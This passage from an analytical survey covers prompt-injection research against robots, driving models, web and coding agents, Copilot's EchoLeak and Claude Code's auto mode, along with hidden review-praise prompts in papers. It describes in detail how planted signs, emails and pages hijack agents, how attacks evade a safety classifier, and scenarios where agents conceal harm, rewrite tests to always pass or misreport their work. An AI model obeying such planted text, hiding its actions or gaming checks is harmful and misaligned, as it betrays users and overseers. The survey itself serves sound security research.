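*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness with a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. The researchers placed one of 20 short notes on the table, photographed it, and asked a model what the arm should do, but did not move the arm. The notes succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction had no such effect.

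These rates are lower than CHAI's, probably in part because the researchers did not search for the most effective wording. The averages also hide a large difference between types of note. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes that claimed, with no other evidence, to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the task.

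The note appeared in the models' explanations in 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks. When an attack failed, Qwen's explanations usually left the note out, so its better result does not show better judgement. A robot that overlooks a false instruction may also overlook a genuine warning.

Text seems to have less influence on some models when it reaches them through an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed attacks were about five times as effective as attacks in images against GPT-4o and about twice as effective against Claude, but about equally effective against Qwen3-VL and Mistral. Tests that bypass the camera may therefore overstate how often written signs would redirect a robot. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserted the text of imaginary notices directly into the robots' supposed observations, and it describes its success rates as upper bounds for that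 reason.

### When should a robot obey a sign?

A car that ignored every written sign would be dangerous, but these systems obey signs without being able to judge whether a sign has authority. The model receives the sign as part of an image, with no record of who put it there or whether that person had the right to direct traffic.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion" and show that it leads models both to follow signs they should ignore and to ignore signs they should follow. In one example, a driving model turned right because of an arrow on a billboard, then drove past a "Road Closed" sign. In another, a real robot arm picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet, and later refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. They also reproduced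 CHAI's rooftop attack on a Qwen model. These are single cases without success rates.

The measured rates come mainly from image-editing and household tasks. In the editing tests, GPT-4o followed 65 per cent of helpful texts, such as a copyright notice, and 8 per cent of misleading ones. GPT-5 followed 3.7 per cent of the helpful texts and none of the misleading ones. GPT-5 resisted the misleading texts by ignoring nearly all the texts, but a test of attacks alone would not show this and would make it look like the better model.

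A human driver judges an instruction partly by who gives it, since a roadworks worker may wave cars through a red light but an advertiser may not. The driver also considers whether the instruction makes sense, since no sign can authorise driving into a pedestrian. Burbano and colleagues want robots to make this second judgement by checking an instruction against their physical state, surroundings and mission. That check would be enough to reject the signs in the driving and robotic car tests, where the people or the obstacle were in plain view. It would not expose a forged "Road Closed" sign on an empty street, which could fool a human driver too.

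A robot could check a sign's source through authentication, such as a digital signature that proves who issued the sign. UC Santa Cruz reports that the CHAI group plans to explore this. In its paper, however, the group is sceptical about using authentication on public streets, because it requires a known set of trusted parties, such as the members of a household. A map could list permanent signs, but Burbano and colleagues pointed out in their 2026 conference presentation that not all signs are static. Police officers and road crews put up temporary signs when the map is out of date.

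### Defences and what they cost

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.3 per cent for Gemini. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate step cut the rates to 4.1 and 2.9 per cent. Covering all text before the model saw the image stopped every attack. None of the defences harmed the sorting task, which required no reading, but covering text would prevent a robot from finding a medicine by its label or a car from reading road signs.

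Chang and colleagues tried to stop robots from following misleading signs while still letting them use helpful ones. In their defence, one model call transcribes any text in the scene, a second classifies it as helpful or misleading, and a third plans the action. In the editing tests, GPT-4o with this defence followed 99 per cent of helpful texts and 0.7 per cent of misleading ones. DeepSeek, the weakest model, followed only 38 per cent of the helpful texts with the same defence. The defence also handled the billboard, the closed road and the crowded roof correctly.

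Three calls take longer than one, which matters in a moving car. The judging step also receives safety rules written for each type of task, so it may do worse in situations nobody foresaw. Those are the situations where engineers most want a vision-language model. The judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's words. Chang and colleagues found that text falsely reporting a task as complete remained a threat, because the first step passes it on to the others.

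### Vehicles in service

No one appears to have published a test of a CHAI-style sign on a robot or vehicle in commercial service. The closest case is an informal test recorded in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), in which Jason Carr, who makes online videos, stopped Waymo cars by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Viewers suggested that the car had stopped only because a pedestrian was stepping into the road, so he repeated the test from the pavement and the car stopped again, according to Carscoops. The cars seem to have accepted a sign that had no authority, but nothing indicates that a vision-language model was involved.

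Waymo's cars have also misjudged real signs with no attacker present. heise's *Wrong-way driver* describes a car in Phoenix that drove in the wrong lane because roadworks signs confused it. Fortune (2025) reported that another made a U-turn in September 2025 in front of a sign forbidding it. Futurism describes a third that stopped in front of a construction worker giving hand signals and pointing a stop sign at it.

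Waymo has reason to correct such errors even if no one attacks its cars. But a car that follows improvised signs more readily may also be easier to redirect with a forged one. Chang and colleagues found that as models became better at perceiving a scene, they responded more to both helpful and misleading text.

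## A public contest to hijack agents through emails, web pages and code

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and code that the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2 per cent of attempts) and hijacked every model at least once.

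Some of the companies whose models were attacked helped organise the contest. Anthropic proposed it, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), commented on the scoring. Anthropic's models were the hardest to hijack. Participants are unlikely to have attacked them less hard, because the platform hid the models' names and most models had a similar number of attackers.

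### What the attackers could do

Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which a user had asked an agent to do something ordinary. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools, such as an online shop's or a home automation system's. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the published success rates cover the other 37.

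For each indirect prompt injection, the participant controlled only one piece of outside content, such as a marketing email, a product review or a comment in a file. The agent then had a single turn to finish its work, in which it could use several tools.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it did harm and stayed hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken a specific harmful action. A language model then read the agent's reply to the user and scored, among other things, whether the reply gave any sign of the planted instruction. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to stay hidden because users tend to read only the final reply. Most agents also show a log of their actions, but it is usually too long for a person to check. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

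### A deadline the user never hears about

In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. The inbox holds a message about a critical deadline and a marketing email whose content the participant controls. If the attack succeeds, the assistant reads the marketing email, marks the deadline message as read, and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. The user may then miss the deadline without learning that anyone had sent a reminder. This attack is harder to notice than the one in OpenAI's Atlas test, where the resignation letter would have come to light as soon as the chief executive answered it.

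Tighter permissions would not easily prevent this attack, because an email assistant has good reason to mark messages as read. Throughout the contest, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work but clearly against the user's interests. In another scenario, the attacker tried to make a shopping assistant post a one-star review instead of the five-star review the user had requested, and report that it had posted five stars. In a third, a coding agent rewrote a software test to always pass, then presented the change as an improvement.

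### Results by model and by task

The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools, in 4.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents operating a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If they are right, the other scenarios may have produced higher rates partly because they were less realistic. Success rates also varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 per cent of attempts when it operated a screen, nearly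 twice the rate when it used tools.

All these figures depend on what the researchers counted as an attempt. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. Dividing the successes by submissions gives 12.8 per cent, four times the published rate. Dziemian and colleagues divided by all attempts, which better estimates an attacker's chance of success on a single try but may miss a few successes that participants never submitted.

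The success rates also depend on the requirement that the attack stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action much less often, and its reply passed in about 24 per cent of those cases. The 0.5 per cent success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 therefore leaves out most of the cases in which it took the harmful action. An attacker who wants a confidential file may not care what the agent tells the user after sending it.

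### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

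*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. That is a strong claim to base on 44 attacks, some of which failed on any given model. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. But the difference between transfer from robust to weaker models and transfer the other way is too large for these problems to explain. The maker of a weaker model therefore has reason to worry about attacks developed against someone else's product.

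One attack template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from how language models learn to follow instructions, not from a particular product.

The success rates in these repeat tests are not comparable with those in the contest, because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Most of the attacks had succeeded against weaker models, which makes the more robust models look better. In the repeat tests, 2.5 per cent of the attacks worked against Opus 4.5 and 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest, was vulnerable to 16 per cent.

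### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with that model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, so attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30 per cent of the time even if capability made no difference.

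Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore can't rely on capability scores, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests and comparative security tests as a better guide.

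### What the success rate means

The participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew the exact action the agent had to take, including details such as which email to mark as read. A real attacker would have to discover or guess these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

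Other conditions of the contest also made the agents easier to hijack. Gray Swan asked that the separate filters some companies run alongside their models be turned off. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have weakened their resistance to attacks. In the repeat tests, 30 per cent of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded when it used reasoning and 35 per cent when it did not.

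Even so, "upper bound" is too strong if it means that no attacker could do better. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so the rates largely reflect the skill of those people, who were competing for a modest prize. Better-funded attackers might find more attacks that work. The rules also barred attacks over several turns and excluded most attacks that the agent revealed in its reply.

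A rate of 0.5 per cent means that an attack written for a particular task has a one in 200 chance of working. Far fewer than one email in 200 will hijack an assistant, because hardly any emails contain an attack.

### Two hundred tries

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives this probability for other rates and numbers of tries.

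| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.2% (all attempts) | 28% | 80% | over 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 99% | over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict the result of an attack. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of attack texts always work on a certain model and the rest never do. Sending 200 different texts would give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, while sending one text 200 times would give only a 0.5 per cent chance. Real models are less consistent than that, but repeat tests show a strong effect of this kind. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. By comparison, one in 200 new attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

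The attacker's chances also depend on the task. Participants never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, about 1.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the other 13. At that rate, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in one of those 13 scenarios, and no chance in one of the other 24. The average chance across all 37 would be 33 per cent, about half the figure in the table.

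Participants could learn from an agent's responses and change their approach, which favours the attacker. Against several models, successes came faster for a while, possibly because people had found an effective method and reused it. A defender can counter this by blocking a sender or retraining the model, but nobody did so during the contest. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

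Attacks can keep succeeding without revealing new weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. In the contest, one participant produced all 63 successes in the group of attacks built on the most widely effective template. Such repetition also makes the published margins of error look too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues put the attack success rate for tool-using agents between 4.68 and 4.96 per cent, a range that appears to treat every attempt as independent.

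A low success rate per attempt is still not reassuring, because sending another email costs almost nothing and an attacker can send the same one to thousands of people whose assistants all run on the same model.

### Later rounds and newer models

The contest tested models from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Gray Swan planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date. There seems to be no equally detailed analysis of a later round.

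*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a larger competition that began in October. It offered new scenarios each week until 2 November and $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers had made their models substantially more robust since the company's first contest in September 2024, when skilled participants could usually break even the best models within about a day. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to attempt them.

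Success rates from different contests do not measure this progress. An earlier contest, in spring 2025, produced 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). That is 3.4 per cent, almost the same as in the later contest, but the models, tasks and rules had all changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the usual fixed tests of robustness, so those tests can no longer show much further improvement either.

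### Web agents and attackers that adapt

In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier tries. They tested eight models as web agents on nine imitation websites, using a program as the attacker. One version of the program chose its attacks at random, and the other used the results of earlier tries to choose and revise its next attack. An attack succeeded if it caused an unauthorised change, such as a sent message or a completed purchase, that was still in place when the agent stopped. The attack did not have to stay hidden from the user.

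With 100 tries for each model on each site, the random attacker succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time and the adaptive one 20.4 per cent. Halfway through, the adaptive attacker led by 713 successes to 545, and its lead had grown as the tries went on. This supports the view that an attacker's later tries are better than its first ones, but the adaptive attacker may not have an advantage against every model. Huang and colleagues ran it three times against Qwen3-VL and got rates of 14.6, 12.1 and 11.0 per cent. The random attacker had scored 11.6 per cent against the same model, so the difference may be due to chance.

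The overall rates also combine environmental attacks with ones in which the program altered the user's instruction to the agent. Altered instructions succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time, while the four types of attack through the web page succeeded between 14 and 18 per cent. The difference was much greater for two of the newer models. No type of page attack succeeded more than 0.5 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or 2.3 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but altered instructions worked on both in roughly a third of attempts or more. The overall rates for these models, 9.7 and 15.2 per cent, therefore greatly overstate their vulnerability to hostile web pages.

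Other recent models did much worse. Page attacks on GLM-5V-Turbo, another 2026 model, succeeded in 30 to 38 per cent of attempts, close to the range for the much older GPT-4o.

An agent may also begin to follow an attack without completing it. Across the eight models, agents responded to 52.4 per cent of hostile pop-ups, but only 17.1 per cent achieved the attacker's goal. Even an attack that fails can disrupt the user's work. Agents completed 61.9 per cent of their ordinary tasks when not under attack and 44.4 per cent when facing the adaptive attacker.

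A web page can also lead an agent to give away private information. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered copies of 80 real web pages so that logging in seemed necessary, although the user's task did not require it. They tested agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,175 ordinary tasks. On average, the agents followed the false login link in 93 per cent of cases and typed private details, invented for the test, into the attacker's page in 86 per cent. With up to nine tries per page, the attack succeeded at least once on every page against every model.

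Guo and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, and the attack worked in all of them, succeeding in 68 to 89 per cent of cases. The programs varied less in how often they followed the link than in how often they then completed the form.

The attacker in these tests did not know what the user had asked for, so had less information than the contest's participants, whose highest success rate against any model was 8.5 per cent. An upper bound from one setting therefore does not carry over to another. The tests used different models from the contest, gave the attacker control of the whole page instead of one piece of content, and did not require the attack to stay hidden. The researchers had also given each agent the private details at the start of its task, and an agent that does not have a user's password cannot type it into a false login page.

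## Poisoned web pages and emails against products in use

Researchers have also hijacked agents in commercial products, and the makers have responded differently. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a vulnerability that let an email make its office assistant leak data, and it rated the vulnerability critical. In August 2026, a researcher reported that a web page could lead Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code. Anthropic replied that the safeguard he had bypassed was never a security guarantee.

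### An email that could make Copilot leak data

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this to obtain internal data. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email with other material, and its answer passes sensitive information to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack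 because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attack got past all of Copilot's safeguards, including a classifier meant to detect planted instructions.

Ravia calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The mistake was to let a stranger's email influence what Copilot did with internal files. No single permission was wrong, because Copilot was entitled to read both the email and the files.

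Aim Security demonstrated the complete attack but published no success rate. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was real, and reports that there was no evidence of anyone using it against customers.

### How Microsoft responded

Aim Security reported the problem privately. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, repairs had begun by April, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and it published an advisory on 11 June 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could protect every customer at once without requiring them to install anything.

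Microsoft gave EchoLeak the number CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The entry also classifies EchoLeak as command injection, an older kind of flaw that, unlike prompt injection, programmers can usually repair completely.

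Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and thanked Aim Security for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". It also promised additional layers of defence. The company thus accepted responsibility for fixing the problem. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

The main complaint was that the fix took too long. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, thought about five months was a very long time. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, one possible reason was that this was a new kind of flaw, and it took time to find and instruct the right teams. If so, uncertainty about who was responsible for fixing it left customers exposed for longer.

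Gruss also blamed the design of such agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. Microsoft's fix blocked the attack Aim Security had found but did not solve that wider problem. Researchers have since found other ways to extract data from Copilot. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* describes flaws with identifiers from 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports one that attackers could exploit with a specially made link, which Microsoft patched in August. That flaw shows that Microsoft may have to keep making such repairs, but not that its fix for EchoLeak failed.

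### A web page that led Claude Code to run an attacker's code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands on the user's own computer. In manual mode, the user must approve risky actions before the agent takes them. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

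Twelve days later, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared as a test. In most of his runs, the agent ran his code on the computer, which turned an environmental attack into a direct compromise. The code had the same access as the user, so a real attacker could have looked for files and passwords.

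Press reports gave the success rate as "up to 80 per cent", or four runs out of five. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the full counts. The main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that the samples were small. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent, so the tests show that the attack was repeatable but not how often it would work.

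Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about prompt injection, initially described the attack in those terms, but then accepted a reader's objection that the agent had never followed an instruction from the website. Willison (2026) now calls it "more of a confused environment attack". The site gave false information about its contents, and the agent made a series of reasonable-looking decisions based on it.

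In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode's reviewing model, which had let the program start, blocked the attempt.

### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", a label for reports that are useful but do not require a fix. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, paraphrases its answer as "working as designed". According to Rehberger's account, as summarised by Crosley, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. It does not expect the classifier to catch a determined attack made up of steps that each look harmless. It considers the real security boundary to be isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections.

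Anthropic had given similar advice before. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic's security documentation advises running commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, especially when the agent deals with outside web services.

Anthropic also has an argument for auto mode that does not require a perfect classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, many of them probably without reading carefully. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is approving nearly everything. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.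 The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the difference is large.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because people who choose different modes may do different work.

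### The dispute over a rate of zero

Rehberger considers it inconsistent for Anthropic to advertise an attack success rate of zero and then, in its reply, treat a successful attack as outside what the feature promises. The company had commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Willison, an Anthropic engineer wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

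Trajectory Labs' rate of zero and Rehberger's successes can both be correct, because they come from different kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, without adapting them to the newer models, while Rehberger designed his attack for the product he was testing. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could adapt their attacks, and their success suggests how much adaptation matters.

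If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true success rate was below about 0.4 per cent. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper bound to about 4 per cent, and even that applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because even without it the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode, which suggests that they were not trivial.

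Crosley agrees with Anthropic's reply but thinks the company should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That seems right. A user who read only the announcement would have learned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and that they should personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, but would not have seen the earlier recommendation to isolate the agent.

Anthropic has since tightened auto mode. A version released on 1 September no longer automatically approves certain attempts to obtain cloud credentials or evade network restrictions. Crosley points out that Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

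### Defect, limitation or the user's responsibility

Each company's choice of category also decides who has to act.

| Category | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | EchoLeak | The maker repairs the product |
| Accepted limitation | Rehberger's attack on auto mode | The maker explains the limit, and the user isolates the agent or accepts the risk |
| User's responsibility | Files changed in Claude Code's "auto-accept-edits" mode | The user decides whether to turn the mode on and answers for the result |

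The last example comes from the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. In auto-accept-edits mode, the agent can change files without asking, and other software may then run them. The rules, as of May 2026, make this "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode". Anthropic does treat ways of bypassing the manual permission prompt as vulnerabilities, and was working on a broader fix for them at the time. An attacker's code could run on the user's computer in all these cases, but whether Anthropic counts that as a defect depends on which safeguard failed.

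There are good reasons to treat EchoLeak and Rehberger's attack differently. Copilot's customers could reasonably expect that a stranger would not be able to extract their files by sending an email, and they had no practical way to prevent it, whereas Claude Code's users can run the agent in a virtual machine. Microsoft could also close a specific route by which data left its service, but no one knows how to build a classifier that recognises every harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps.

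But the argument that users can protect themselves is weaker when the risky setting is the default. Someone who starts Claude Code and finds it in auto mode may not know they had a choice, unlike someone who turns on auto-accept-edits themselves. Anthropic notifies users of the change, but seeing a notice doesn't mean they have made an informed decision to accept the risk. In October, the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so many people who are not programmers will start using it.

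When Anthropic explained why it built auto mode, it called isolating the agent "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and many tasks require access to the network or the computer. The company relies on a boundary that it knows many users will find inconvenient. Tesla's response to the stickers on the road had a similar weakness, because it relied on drivers to stay ready to correct the car.

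Anthropic provides the isolation itself when Claude Code runs on its servers instead of the user's computer. Each session then has its own virtual machine, with limited network access by default. An attack like Rehberger's might still run code there, but it would reach much less. The division of responsibility therefore depends partly on how the maker delivers the product.

Whether a flaw is classed as a vulnerability or an accepted limitation also affects what other people learn about it. A numbered vulnerability has a public entry that records the affected product and the flaw's severity. With an accepted limitation, each new user has to find the warning in the documentation, and the maker has no repair to complete. Anthropic is right that a classifier should not be the only barrier between a hostile website and a user's passwords. But if the company makes that classifier the default, it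 should also make isolation the default, or at least tell users plainly that they need it.

### What attackers have put on the open web

Rehberger and Aim Security attacked products to test them, but criminals have also started to plant content for agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web and described in July 2026. In both, the attackers tried to raise their pages in search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, and the pages contained text for agents that was hidden from human readers.

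One page was disguised as software documentation. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment for the worthless key to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other campaign imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one and rank it first, so a person who trusted the agent's recommendation could have ended up on the attacker's site.

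Zscaler tested the pages on its own agent with 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. That is 15 per cent of the models, but it is not an attack success rate because Zscaler counted models instead of attempts. The figure also does not account for how many people use each model.

Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave them the real site, no model made this mistake. Better resistance to instructions would only partly solve this problem, because the agent also needs a reliable way to check which site is genuine.

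These findings establish that attackers are trying to exploit agents, but not that they have succeeded. The payments happened in Zscaler's tests, and Mascellino reports no confirmed victims. The evidence for the three cases differs in this respect:

| Case | Who created the hostile content | What happened in tests | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Copilot leaked data | None, according to Microsoft |
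| Claude Code | A researcher | The agent ran the researcher's code in 10 of 15 runs | None reported |
| Pages found by Zscaler | Criminals | 4 of 26 models paid | None reported |

Victims of the payment scam would be hard to find even if there were many. A company may not notice an unexplained $3 charge among an agent's other expenses. Payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are often publicly visible, but the same site also tried to cheat human developers, so a payment does not show whether a person or an agent was deceived.

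At least one attack on a coding agent has gone further. Crosley mentions an incident in which an attacker opened an issue, a public bug report, on GitHub, and malware then shipped in the next release of Cline, a coding agent. Users could be exposed by downloading that release, without sending an agent to a hostile page.

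## Documents written to sway an AI's judgement

Some attackers want an AI system to reach a wrong verdict that a person will then act on. In July 2025, journalists found research papers with hidden instructions telling any AI tool that reviewed them to praise the work. If such an attack succeeds, an editor receives a better review than the paper deserves, even though the AI has sent no email and changed no file.

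Attacks that sway an AI's judgement are harder to prevent than attacks that make it take a harmful action. A company can block an agent from making payments, but a reviewing tool has to give opinions to be useful. The damage is also harder to notice, because honest reviewers often disagree and a favourable review is not suspicious in itself.

### Hidden requests for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 papers, whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the papers were in computer science, and none had yet been peer reviewed. The instructions were in white text or tiny type that human readers would miss.

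*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers. Ten contain a request for a positive review, three contain a request to recommend acceptance, and two contain both. The other three contain an outline of the strengths to praise.

The authors disagreed about whether this was wrong. An associate professor at KAIST in South Korea called it inappropriate and told Nikkei Asia that the paper would not be presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Another author, in the Blog of the APA (2025), compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if no one breaks the rules.

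ICML rejected this defence. Its *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct and compares it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

The hot sauce comparison is also weak because hot sauce harms only the thief, while a request for praise helps the author at the expense of everyone competing for the same places. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could have hidden a request for an unusual phrase instead. Springer Nature allows AI in parts of the review process, so a hidden request could also distort the work of a reviewer who is following the rules.

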